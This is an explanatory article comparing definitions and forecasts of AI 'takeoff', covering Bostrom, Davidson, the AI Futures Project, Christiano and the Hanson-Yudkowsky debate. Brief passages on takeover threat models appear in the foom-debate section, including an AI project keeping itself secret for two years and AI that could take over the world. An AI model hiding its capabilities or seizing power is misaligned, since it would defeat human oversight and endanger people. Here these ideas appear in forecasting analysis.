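# What "slow takeoff" means, and whether the time from narrow AI to AGI can be compared with the time from AGI to superintelligence

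## What do narrow AI, general AI, superintelligence and takeoff mean?

Takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level ability to ability far beyond it. It usually runs from artificial general intelligence (AGI) to superintelligence. AGI is AI that can do roughly all cognitive tasks about as well as a human professional. Superintelligence is AI vastly better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Researchers have argued for decades about how long takeoff would last. One answer is often called "slow takeoff", but people mean different things by "slow". Some count years, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who sorts takeoffs into slow, moderate and fast. Others look at how quickly the world economy grows, or at whether abilities rise smoothly or in jumps.

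AI research as a named field began in 1956, with a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI arrives in 2028 and superintelligence in 2040. The first interval is then 72 years and the second is twelve. Twelve years is short compared with 72, but very long compared with the weeks that some forecasts give for AI to pass from human level to superintelligence. Whether a twelve-year takeoff counts as slow depends first on what counts as AGI and what counts as superintelligence.

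### Three regions on one scale

Narrow AI is a system that performs well on one task or a small family of tasks but cannot carry that ability over to others. The standard example is AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that plays the board game Go at a superhuman level and has beaten leading human players, but can't do anything else. Narrowness is a matter of degree. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, note that driving a car is a more general task than playing chess, and that AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, reached the top level in several board games. There is no agreed number of games, or kinds of task, that a system must master before it stops being narrow. Today's language models are even harder to call narrow, since the same model can draft a contract, write code and translate a letter.

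AGI has no agreed example, so this one is imagined. A system would meet the professional standard if a firm could assign it to bookkeeping in January, customer contracts in March and software testing in June, and it learned each job about as fast as a competent new employee and did it about as well. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, sets a lower standard, the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. A system could meet the lower standard years before the higher one.

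It also wouldn't reach either threshold in every skill at once. Genewein and colleagues observe that current models are already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count as AGI. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start. Such a system's abilities are jagged, far above people's in some skills and level with them in others, so there is no single moment at which it is "as intelligent as a human".

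The same study sets an unusually high bar for superintelligence, which it defines as a system that outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of human experts in virtually every domain of human activity. As a rough test, a superintelligence would reliably beat tens of thousands of experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and would need a tenth of the time or less. For example, it would have to make more progress in one year than a chip company with tens of thousands of engineers could make between 2010 and 2020. The test fixes the technology at 2010 because people with better tools can do more, so the human standard would otherwise keep rising. In the extreme case, the experts could build a superintelligence and give it the problem.

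This region also covers a wide range of systems. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made an early distinction within it in *Technological Singularity* (1993), between "weak superhumanity", a mind much like a human one that runs far faster, and "strong superhumanity", a mind of a different quality. He asks whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach even one human insight after a thousand years of dog thoughts. On the DeepMind definitions, a system that matched human experts across the board without exceeding them would fall between AGI and superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues decline to name that middle ground.

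The reason they can afford to be relaxed about thresholds is that they think of intelligence as a continuum, and they borrow a formal measure to support the idea. The measure is the Legg-Hutter score, after the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who are both among the study's authors. In symbols:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, meaning a task with its rules and rewards. V(π, μ) is the reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that generates the environment, so each extra bit halves the task's weight. The sum runs over all computable environments, which makes the score an average of performance on every task a computer could pose, with simpler tasks counting for more. Nobody can calculate it exactly, and the study uses it as a guide to thinking, not as a test. AIXI, a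 theoretical agent that no real computer could run, gets the highest possible score by definition. The formula doesn't mark a human level, and "AGI" and "superintelligence" are names that people give to ranges of scores.

The length of a takeoff therefore depends on the definitions used, even if everyone agrees on what AI can do and when. Suppose that AI matches the median person in 2028, matches professionals in 2030, far surpasses the best individual experts in 2035 and overtakes the largest expert organisations in 2040. Under the DeepMind definitions, takeoff lasts twelve years, from 2028 to 2040. If takeoff instead runs from matching professionals to far surpassing the best individual experts, it lasts five years, from 2030 to 2035.

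The computer scientist Toby Walsh raises the related problem that growth that looks explosive on one measure of intelligence can look steady on another, such as a logarithmic scale. Everitt and colleagues list this among the objections to the idea of runaway AI progress. Counting calendar years avoids this problem, but only after someone has defined the two endpoints.

### Takeoff is not the same as a timeline

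A timeline is how long it is from today until a given milestone. Takeoff duration is the time between two milestones. People run the two together easily, because "fast" and "soon" both sound like urgency, but any timeline can go with any takeoff:

| | Takeoff lasts one year | Takeoff lasts thirty years |
|---|---|---|
| **AGI arrives in 2028** | Superintelligence in 2029 | Superintelligence in 2058 |
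| **AGI arrives in 2060** | Superintelligence in 2061 | Superintelligence in 2090 |

Someone who expects AGI in 2028 and a thirty-year takeoff sounds confident of rapid progress when discussing AGI but sceptical of it when discussing superintelligence, which they expect in 2058. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 and a one-year takeoff expects superintelligence in 2061, only three years later. Their plans should still differ a great deal, because the first person expects three decades with AGI before anything far surpasses it, and the second expects about one year.

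In 1993, Vinge expected a long wait for greater-than-human intelligence and then an abrupt takeoff. He wrote in his essay that he would be surprised if such intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, a wait of 12 to 37 years. Once it came, he thought a "Posthuman era" might be a month or two away, or a day or two. Genewein and colleagues also separate the timeline from the takeoff. They study AI progress after AGI "independent of when" AGI arrives, and set out four possible routes from AGI to superintelligence.

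The two quantities may still be causally connected. If AGI came late, it would probably have far more computing power available to it, which could shorten the takeoff. But that claim needs its own evidence, because it does not follow from the meaning of the words.

### Good's argument

The idea that AI progress might run away goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. His argument is short enough to set out in full:

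1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. Those machines could do the same in turn. The result is an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

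The first three steps are hard to fault if they mean only that the machine would outdo human designers. Step 4 also requires each machine to improve on itself by enough to keep the series going. If the second machine is 10% better than the first, the third 5% better than the second, the fourth 2.5% better than the third, and so on, ability levels off about 21% above where it began. If instead each generation doubles in ability and takes half as long to build as the one before, and the first takes a year, ability passes any given level before the end of the second year. Good's steps are compatible with both cases, and also with steady gains that take a decade each, so they don't establish how long the process would take.

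The second case is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself rises as the quantity grows. Genewein and colleagues call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption. They point out that friction in finite systems normally bends the curve into an S shape long before it reaches infinity, though it is unknown where friction would begin for AI that does AI research. Walsh also questions whether growth would continue. He argues that improvement may run into diminishing returns or a ceiling, and asks why progress should take off at the human level in particular. Everitt and colleagues find these points far from conclusive. One reply they cite, from Bostrom, is that a digital mind might think up to a million times faster than a human, and so do more than a thousand years of mental work in a day. That speed would help with thinking, but it is less clear that it would help with experiments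 that take a month to run.

Good's intelligence explosion starts with a machine that already far surpasses every human being. In today's vocabulary, that machine is closer to superintelligence than to AGI, so his explosion begins roughly where takeoff, as most people now define it, ends. Later writers start the explosion earlier, with AI that is good enough at AI research to speed it up.

Good also thought that an ultraintelligent machine would probably appear within the twentieth century. None did, but his argument about what would happen after one appeared is still about as strong or as weak as it was in 1965.

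### One project or many?

In late 2008, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had a long exchange of blog posts centred on who would own the machine, a question Good did not have to answer. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) contains the posts and a later live debate. "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for a sudden, very large rise in an AI's abilities.

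Yudkowsky argued that an AI that could rewrite its own design would get better at improving itself. Past progress mostly lacked this feedback. Natural selection produced ever better animals, which hardly ever changed how natural selection works, and humans produced ever better science with the same brains. He argued that not much would happen until an AI passed some threshold of ability, after which a single project, a "brain in a box in a basement", could leap ahead of the whole world.

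Hanson answered with the example of Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who understood in the 1960s that computer tools could help people build better computer tools. His team produced the mouse and a working hypertext system, and gave a famous demonstration of them in 1968. Hanson thought this team was as well placed as any to improve itself into dominance, yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation is that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He added that growth usually has many loops in which one improvement speeds up another, and that these loops nearly always add up to ordinary exponential growth.

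The Engelbart case is good evidence that better tools for human researchers do not by themselves let a small team get far ahead of everyone else. It is weaker evidence about a system that does the research itself, because people still limited the speed of research in Engelbart's laboratory. Yudkowsky had no example of a fully self-improving system and relied on an analogy with the rise of the human brain. Their underlying disagreement is about intelligence. Yudkowsky held that intelligence is mostly architecture, and that architecture is mostly deep insight, which a small team could have first. Hanson doubted that architecture matters so much more than accumulated content, which no small team could gather alone.

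In a live debate with Hanson in 2011, Yudkowsky summed up the alternatives as "highly centralized" and "highly decentralized", neither of which describes speed. The Astral Codex Ten post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Hanson as expecting gradual change like the Industrial Revolution, with inventions building on one another over decades or centuries. But in 2008 Yudkowsky was arguing against Hanson's extrapolation from farming and industry, under which the economy would double every month, compared with about every 25 years now. Many projects advancing side by side could therefore still transform the world quickly.

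Duration still matters because it determines what other people have time to do. Hanson took Yudkowsky to be describing a takeover within about a week, which Hanson estimated would need about sixty doublings of capability. Yudkowsky replied that his argument would still hold if the foom took two years, since a computer performing two billion steps a second would complete an enormous number of steps in that time. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that two years of secrecy would be difficult but hardly unheard of.

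According to the Astral Codex Ten essay, Yudkowsky's whole process could take anywhere from a few hours to a few years, depending on where one starts measuring, but not decades. But a project that took twelve years to reach superintelligence would have to protect its lead against rivals who could watch it, copy it and hire away its staff, and against governments that could change the law several times. Hanson's objection is much stronger over twelve years, unless most of the gain comes in the last few months.

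## How long does a takeoff have to last to be called slow?

### Bostrom's three speeds

The best-known answer comes from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in which he measures takeoff from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading-group guide to the book, Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries.

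Bostrom links the speed of a takeoff to how people could respond. In a fast takeoff, they would have almost no time to deliberate and might not notice anything unusual until it was too late, so the outcome would depend on preparations already in place. In a moderate takeoff, they could respond, but mostly with existing institutions and security systems, because building new ones would take too long. A slow takeoff would give governments time to try one policy after another, train new experts, negotiate treaties and work out how to enforce them. Bostrom thought most preparations made before a slow takeoff would become obsolete because people would find better ones along the way.

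The boundaries between the categories are imprecise. Three weeks falls between fast and moderate, and twelve years is longer than "months or years" usually suggests but too short for "decades". The moderate category is also very wide. It includes both a two-month takeoff and a nine-year one, although a legislature that could pass several laws in nine years might pass none in two months.

Later writers have kept Bostrom's definitions but do not always use "slow" or its synonyms in his sense. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American policy research organisation RAND, sets out his three speeds. (Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it.) The report then describes a "gradual" takeoff as one that unfolds "over years", which Bostrom would call moderate.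 It matches the opposing "rapid" view, in which years of progress fit into months or weeks, to Bostrom's fast or moderate speeds. Two people could therefore disagree about whether takeoff will be gradual or rapid while both expecting a moderate takeoff in Bostrom's sense.

Sarma and colleagues also cite a definition by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. This definition measures economic growth rather than the time between two levels of ability, so it can conflict with Bostrom's if abilities rise quickly inside laboratories before anyone deploys the systems.

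### From a fifth of cognitive work to all of it

Tom Davidson starts the clock well before AI reaches human level. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, he counts the years between the point at which AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and the point at which it could readily automate all of them. Several words in that definition have a technical meaning:

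- A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely or that the human brain does. A plumber's diagnosis of a leak counts, but the turning of the wrench does not.
- Each task counts in proportion to what people earned by doing it in 2020, so a well-paid hour weighs more than a badly paid one.
- "Readily" means that using AI for the task would be profitable, and that organisations could make the necessary changes within a year if they made it a priority.
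- "Automate" requires enough computing power to run the AI in place of everyone who does the task. One brilliant system with no spare chips to run copies on would not qualify.

The definition concerns what organisations could do with AI, whether or not they do it. A law that kept AI out of hospitals would slow its effects on medicine but wouldn't change the date when AI became able to do the work.

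Davidson admits that 20% is a fairly arbitrary starting point. He thinks 5% would be too low, because one or two isolated successes such as self-driving vehicles could account for it, and 50% too high, because by then AI might already be transforming the economy. He estimates that 20% would be worth roughly $10 trillion a year, since world output is about $100 trillion a year and about half of that pays for human labour.

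The full version of the study, *Takeoff speeds report*, lists other possible pairs of milestones. One runs from AI that doubles humanity's total cognitive output to AI that multiplies it by ten. Another runs from AI that makes more than 30% of world leaders realise it will be transformative to AI that gives whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage. The intervals a government would most want to know are often the hardest to forecast, and Davidson chose one that he could calculate with his economic model. For the broader interval from significantly capable AI to billions of AGIs, he treats one month as clearly fast and fifty years as clearly slow, but sets no dividing line between them.

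Davidson estimates how long takeoff would last from a distance and a speed, as one would for a journey. The distance is how much more "effective compute" it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than AI that can do a fifth of them. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, so an algorithm that does the same job with half the computation doubles it. His best guess is that full automation needs 10,000 times as much as automating a fifth of tasks, though he considers anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible.

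He acknowledges that the evidence for that figure is weak. Comparisons of brain size and ability, among animals and among humans, suggest a small gap, but the length of tasks could suggest a large one. If an AI can learn the easier tasks from attempts that last a second but must learn the hardest from attempts that last a year, the hardest could require about 30 million times as much training computation, because a year has about 30 million seconds. *Takeoff speeds report* lowers this estimate, on the view that even the weaker AI would need to learn from attempts longer than a second and that AGI could learn from attempts shorter than a year.

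The speed comes from spending on the largest training run, the computation each dollar buys, and better algorithms. Davidson then adds complications one at a time:

| What the calculation includes | Time from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Human investment only, in a simple model | 8 years |
| Human investment only, with more bottlenecks | about 12 years |
| AI that also speeds up research and economic growth | about 5 years |
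| Many runs with varied assumptions (median) | about 3 years |

In the simple model, effective compute grows about threefold a year on average, so it takes eight years to reach 10,000 times the starting level. The time falls from twelve years to five because AI does part of the research and enlarges the economy that pays for it. The median falls further partly because the assumptions are linked. If AGI is fairly easy to train, it cannot also need 100 million times as much effective compute as the weaker AI, so the runs leave out many of the longest transitions between the two.

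Assuming no sudden jumps of the kind his model leaves out, Davidson also put about 15% on a takeoff of less than a year and about 60% on less than five years. The shortest takeoffs mostly happen when the gap is small and a company can cross much of it by putting a larger share of the world's existing chips into one training run. He left the remaining 40% or so for takeoffs of more than five years because AI's strengths are uneven. An AI that memorises enormous amounts and never gets tired might take over a fifth of cognitive work long before it could handle tasks where training data is scarce or mistakes would do serious harm. Davidson's overall estimates, which allow for sudden jumps, have a median of three years, a 20% chance of less than ten months and a 10% chance of more than twenty years. All of these figures assume that full automation arrives by 2100.

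The answer depends on which tasks he counts. If the same percentages refer only to tasks in AI software and hardware research, his median rises from three years to five. He expects AI to reach the 20% mark earlier for those tasks than for tasks in the whole economy, so the measured period starts sooner.

We also can't directly observe when a takeoff starts. In 2023 Davidson inferred from the size of the AI market, which analysts put at $10 billion to $100 billion, that AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks. But market size reflects what customers have already bought, and his definition includes whatever they could profitably adopt within a year. If adoption is slow, the true share of tasks could be several times higher.

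### A ladder of AI researchers

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, starts its clock with a particular skill. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, begin with AI that can write code as well as the best engineer at a leading AI company, because they expect AI that does AI research to drive the rest of the takeoff. They estimate how long each step would take people working alone, and how much AI would speed that work up:

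| Milestone | What the AI can do | Speed-up of AI software progress | Human-only time to next milestone | Forecast time to next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding of the best human engineer, much faster and in many copies | 5 times | 4 years | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | All the work of the best human AI researcher, much faster and in many copies | 25 times | 19 years | 0.3 years |
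| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research vastly better than the best human's | 250 times | 95 years | 0.16 years |
| Superintelligence | Every cognitive task, vastly better than the best human | 2,000 times | – | – |

The times in the table are medians. The "human-only" times are for a hypothetical case in which a company has built, say, a superhuman coder but its staff aren't allowed to use it to speed up their research. For both the human-only and AI-assisted cases, Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the computing power used for training doesn't grow, so every gain has to come from better software.

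To turn human-only time into calendar time, they divide by the speed-up, which itself rises as the AI improves. Suppose a step needs H years of human-only work and the speed-up rises exponentially from a to b as the work gets done. The step then takes

T = H × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a)

For the step from SAR to superintelligent AI researcher, H is 19, a is 25 and b is 250, which gives 0.30 years (about three and a half months). Dividing 19 by the starting speed-up gives nine months, and by the final speed-up, one month. Kokotajlo and Lifland run a simulation over a wide range of values, but this simple formula reproduces their medians for the last two steps. For the first step it gives 0.4 years, compared with their 0.3, partly because they allow a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher.

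The 19 years come from an argument about diminishing returns. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that AI software will have taken about ten years' worth of research, measured at the 2025 pace, when AI first matches the median researcher at a leading company. They suppose that people would need five more years to reach SAR, which would bring the total to fifteen years, or 1.5 times as much. They define the superintelligent AI researcher so that the next gap in skill is twice as large. Total research must therefore grow by a factor of 1.5 twice, from fifteen years to about 34, an increase of about 19. If the earlier gap took ten years instead of five, the same method would give 60 years.

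The evidence for the speed-ups is weaker. A superhuman coder might write code about a hundred times as fast as people do, but Kokotajlo and Lifland expect only a fivefold gain overall, because research also involves waiting for experiments and deciding what to try next. For SAR they tried three methods, which gave speed-ups of 417, 26 and 24 times. They rejected 417 as implausibly high and settled on 25. The other two estimates are not fully independent, because both include the same factor of 2.5 for raising every researcher to the level of the best. That factor comes from a survey of eight friends who work or used to work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

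Kokotajlo and Lifland's median estimate for the time from superhuman coder to superintelligence is about a year. Their 80% range runs from about two weeks to 56 years for the step from superhuman AI researcher to superintelligent AI researcher, and from about four days to more than a century for the last step. Their forecast therefore covers nearly everything from Bostrom's fast takeoff to his slow one. The professional forecasters they consulted expected a little slower progress, with a median of one year for the step that Kokotajlo and Lifland expect to take under four months. In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

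They also published a revised model that month. Its milestones run from an automated coder through SAR to superintelligence, and include top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. TED-AI is easier to compare with other definitions because it describes general ability, as AGI does, while a superhuman coder or researcher could still be weak at law or medicine. But it is a higher standard than AGI, since matching the top experts in a field is harder than matching an ordinary professional.

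### One future timed three ways

Bostrom, Davidson and the AI Futures Project would give the same future different lengths. Imagine the following sequence, with dates chosen only for illustration:

| Year | What happens | Whose clock starts or stops |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks | Davidson's starts |
| 2030 | First superhuman coder | AI Futures Project's starts |
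| 2031 | First superhuman AI researcher | |
| 2032 | AI could readily automate 100% of cognitive tasks, as well as a human professional | Davidson's stops, Bostrom's starts |
| 2036 | First superintelligent AI researcher | |
| 2044 | Superintelligence | Bostrom's and AI Futures Project's stop |

The takeoff lasts three years by Davidson's definition, twelve by Bostrom's and fourteen by the AI Futures Project's. Davidson's period ends when Bostrom's begins, so the two don't overlap. If superintelligence arrived in 2033 instead of 2044, the takeoff would still last three years by Davidson's definition, but only one by Bostrom's. Davidson rejects a slow takeoff in Bostrom's sense, which would last "decades or centuries", but he bases this on a separate estimate, not on his median of three years. His best guess is that AGI would lead to superintelligence in less than a year, because it would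 multiply the effort going into AI software more than tenfold when algorithms were already doubling in efficiency roughly every year.

Comparison with the AI Futures Project is harder because it measures takeoff from the first superhuman coder, while Davidson measures it from the point when AI can automate 20% of all cognitive work. Either could come first, though in the imagined sequence the coder appears one year after the 20% point. If the coder appeared in 2027 instead, the AI Futures takeoff would last seventeen years, even if the dates of AGI and superintelligence stayed the same.

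### Does slow mean long, or smooth?

Choosing a start and an end wouldn't settle every argument about slow takeoff, because many people use "slow" to mean smooth, or continuous. A smooth takeoff has no sudden jumps in ability, however long it lasts.

Raymond Arnold objected to this usage in a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*. He had long taken "slow takeoff" to mean one that lasted more years. He thinks Christiano popularised the term and happened to expect both a smoother takeoff and a longer wait for it, which made the two ideas easy to confuse. Arnold argues that a smooth takeoff may well finish sooner, because people can use each generation of AI to help build the next, which speeds up progress early. If ability instead arrives in one late jump, AI contributes little to AI research until near the end. Arnold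 also worried that policymakers would hear "slow" and assume they had plenty of time.

Davidson's model supports this argument's claim about arrival dates. With the difficulty of AGI held fixed, he found that making takeoff two years shorter delays full automation by about three years, because the weaker systems have less time to help. For example, a six-year takeoff might run from 2030 to 2036 and a four-year one from 2035 to 2039, so the takeoff that is slower by Davidson's measure finishes three years earlier. The result depends on holding difficulty fixed, because if AGI is easier to build than people expect, it can both arrive sooner and follow more quickly from the weaker systems.

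A smooth takeoff can also be short. One reply to Arnold describes a case in which AI keeps improving steadily with more computation, and superintelligence needs only about three times as much training computation as the first transformative AI. The two would arrive about a year apart, without any sudden jump. That figure is reasonable, since the computation used to train leading models has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010, according to Sarma and colleagues, and at that rate it triples in less than a year. Conversely, a takeoff could last thirty years and consist of three sudden advances, each followed by a decade of little change.

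Arnold preferred "smooth" and "sharp", or the older "soft" and "hard". He would have accepted "continuous" and "discontinuous" but doubted that people would keep using such long words. He included a poll in the post, and readers suggested more options and found fault with most of them. "Smooth" doesn't indicate how many years anyone would have. "Soft" and "gradual" still sound as though ordinary people could keep up. "Long" and "short" takeoff describe duration but are easy to confuse with long and short timelines. Some readers wanted to drop speed altogether and ask whether power would end up with one project or many, which is closer to what Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about in 2008.

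One commenter also defended the word "slow", comparing takeoff to carrying an ice-cream cake to a party. A train that leaves later than a car may arrive after it, but the train is still faster because its trip is shorter, and the length of the trip is what matters if the cake might melt. On this view, a short takeoff can be called "fast" even if it happens late. The commenter was right about the ordinary meaning of "fast", but came to accept that people who have just been discussing how soon AGI will arrive could easily hear it as "soon".

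One commenter in the thread rejected the search for a better pair of words, pointing out that "slow" means more than ten years to one person and more than six months to another. People also choose different start and end points. Some start counting when AI doubles the speed of AI research, others when it multiplies it by ten, and some stop only near the limits of intelligence. The commenter instead states a start, an end and an estimated number of years. The interval this commenter cares about most runs from when senior officials realise what is coming to when AI systems could take over the world if they tried, because governments might take unprecedented action during that time. Another reader suggested at least naming the unit, as in "a months-long takeoff".

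A third commenter had already added a numerical option to the poll, with separate figures for the years until transformative AI, from there to human-level AGI, and from there to superintelligence. The commenter's own forecast, as of mid-2024, was 1.5/1/0.5, and a friend's was 4/2/0.1. The friend expected superintelligence to take twice as long to arrive, about six years instead of three, but expected the last step to take about five weeks instead of six months. Neither "slow" nor "fast" alone would describe how the two forecasts differ. The commenter also knew people whose expectations looked more like 20/80/never.

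Figures like these are clumsy in conversation, and a skilled forecaster can still be badly wrong about them. But other people can check a forecast given in figures, which is hard to do with one that only says "slow". Figures for length still leave out how the gains are spread over time. A twelve-year takeoff might bring half of its gains by the sixth year, or almost none until the last six months, and a government that expected even progress would find out very late that it was wrong. The reply against pairs of words makes a similar point, that a good description of a takeoff would include what AI can do at each stage.

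## What counts as slow when takeoff is measured by economic output?

### Four years before one year

In 2018, Paul Christiano defined slow takeoff in terms of world output, the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins, and fast otherwise. Christiano also expected output to double in eight years before it doubled in two.

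These doubling times correspond to the following growth rates:

| Time for output to double | Average growth per year |
|---|---|
| 23 years (roughly today's pace) | 3% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

Growth doesn't have to be steady for a takeoff to be slow by Christiano's definition. If output grew by 5%, 10%, 20% and 45% in successive years, it would double over those four years, so the takeoff would count as slow even if output doubled again in the fifth. The economy would still go from nearly normal growth to doubling every year in about four years. If the first four years instead brought growth of 3%, 3%, 10% and 40%, output would rise by only 63% before the one-year doubling, and the takeoff would be fast. Both transitions look much shorter than the decades Bostrom had in mind.

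Christiano chose this test because he thought people disagreed mainly about the years before anyone builds powerful AGI. A worse version of a technology is usually easier to build than the finished one, and he thought a worse AGI would have almost as large an effect. He therefore expected AI that could make the economy grow by perhaps 50% a year to arrive years before AI that could make it grow by 100%. He admitted that nuclear weapons were a large exception to the historical pattern.

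His essay, which Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later discussed passage by passage, also contains an argument about investors. If someone can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, someone else could probably have raised half as much six months earlier to train an AI that would merely transform it, and would have collected six months of enormous profits. If investors take such opportunities, weaker AI will have changed the world a great deal by the time the strongest AI arrives, and many people will already be alarmed. In a fast takeoff, the strongest AI would arrive before the world had changed much.

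Yudkowsky argued that a slightly weaker system can have a much weaker effect. Chimpanzees share most of the human brain's design, but they have not got a tenth of the way to the Moon. He also knew of no cryptocurrency that used most of Bitcoin's ideas a year before Bitcoin and handled a tenth as many transactions. He mainly expected the economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until AI killed everyone, so economists would never see a year of explosive growth.

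He also doubted that weaker AI could get past the rules that limit growth. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that designs one in an hour saves little time, because most of the delay comes from approval. An AI that can build houses cheaply can't build them where construction is illegal. The forum post *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* raises a similar worry, that governments could keep very capable AI tools out of housing and medicine. The tools might improve for years without making most people richer, and a definition based on output would not capture that progress.

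Christiano's argument about investors explains why companies would build and sell weaker systems, but not why regulators would let those systems into most of the economy within four years. Regulation is a weaker objection for work that faces few legal barriers, such as programming, design and AI research itself. It is uncertain whether such work is a large enough part of the economy to double output.

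### The record since 10,000 BC

Christiano picked a ratio of four to one roughly so that a fast takeoff would have no plausible precedent. In *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), the research group AI Impacts checked for precedents using estimates of world output going back to prehistory. For every period in which output doubled, it looked for an earlier doubling that had taken no more than four times as long.

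It found two apparent exceptions. Output doubled in the thousand years from 4000 to 3000 BC, but had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. It also doubled in the 6,000 years from 10,000 to 4000 BC, and there is no record of an earlier doubling within 24,000 years. The records for that era are sparse, but growth was so slow that an earlier doubling seems unlikely. Near the end of the preceding period, output took 15,000 years to grow by $0.6 billion. A doubling required $1.8 billion, which would have taken about 45,000 years at that rate. Agriculture began around 9000 BC, which probably explains the change.

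The Middle Ages were also almost an exception. Output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but had not doubled in the 1,200 years before. They don't count as an exception because output had doubled during an earlier 1,200-year period, ending in 1200. Output fell between 1100 and 1300, so part of the later growth may have been recovery. The Industrial Revolution is not an exception either, so by Christiano's ratio it was slow.

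Christiano accepted that he had been wrong about the lack of precedents, though he was sceptical of the numbers and expected later revisions to make the two accelerations look more gradual. His caution is reasonable, because the figures for early history come largely from population estimates and an assumption that output per person hardly changed. The check shows that a fast takeoff would be very unusual, but it can't rule one out. The most likely exceptions coincide with a new way of producing nearly everything people consumed.

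### A small change in one growth rate

The post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into the part driven by AI and the rest. If the AI part starts out tiny and grows much faster than the rest, it will barely affect total output until shortly before it dominates the economy. AI could then improve gradually for many years, and the growth in world output would still seem sudden.

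Christiano replied with a simple calculation. Suppose that AI output is a perfect substitute for human output, so that total output is the sum of the two. Fix human output at 1. Let A stand for AI output, which multiplies by g every year. The first one-year doubling of the total begins when

1 + gA = 2(1 + A), which gives A = 1/(g − 2)

If AI output triples each year, g is 3, and the doubling begins when AI output reaches 1. Total output is then 2, and a year later it is 4. Four years before the doubling began, AI output was 1/81 and total output was about 1.01. Over those four years, total output grew by a factor of 1.98, just short of a doubling, so takeoff is fast.

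Now let AI output grow 2.5 times a year. The first one-year doubling doesn't begin until AI output reaches 2 and total output reaches 3. Four years earlier the total was about 1.05, so it has grown 2.85 times and takeoff is slow. The table gives some other cases:

| Yearly growth in AI output | AI output when the first one-year doubling begins | Growth in total output over the previous four years | Takeoff |
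|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 2 | 2.85 times | Slow |
| 2.9 times | 1.11 | 2.08 times | Slow |
| 3 times | 1 | 1.98 times | Fast |
| 4 times | 0.5 | 1.50 times | Fast |
| 3 times, with human output growing 3% a year | 0.97 | 2.19 times | Slow |

If human output stays fixed, the boundary between slow and fast takeoff is AI output growing about 2.97-fold a year. If human output grows by 3% a year, the boundary rises to about 3.2-fold, and a yearly tripling of AI output counts as slow instead of fast. Christiano noted in his reply that human growth would push total output past a doubling. No one can measure the growth of AI output precisely enough to distinguish 2.9-fold from 3.1-fold.

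Takeoffs on either side of the line between slow and fast would also feel much the same to people living through them. If AI output triples every year and human output stays fixed, total output grows by about 2%, 7%, 20% and 50% in the four years before the year it doubles. This counts as a fast takeoff, but a government would still see two years of extraordinary growth before the doubling. If AI output instead grows 2.5-fold each year, the takeoff counts as slow and the figures are 7%, 17%, 36% and 67%, so the government would get perhaps one more year of clear warning.

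The real economy is more complicated, and Christiano listed reasons why takeoff might be slower than this model implies:

- People and AI may be complements, meaning that they produce more together than the sum of what each would produce alone. Weaker AI would then raise output earlier. He gave perhaps a 30% chance that one source of complementarity, AI's difficulty with long tasks, would be enough by itself to make takeoff clearly slow.
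- Research also needs computers and experiments, so twice as much labour would not produce twice as much progress.
- Investment in AI has grown very quickly from a small base, and companies will find it harder to keep multiplying their spending once it reaches hundreds of billions of dollars.

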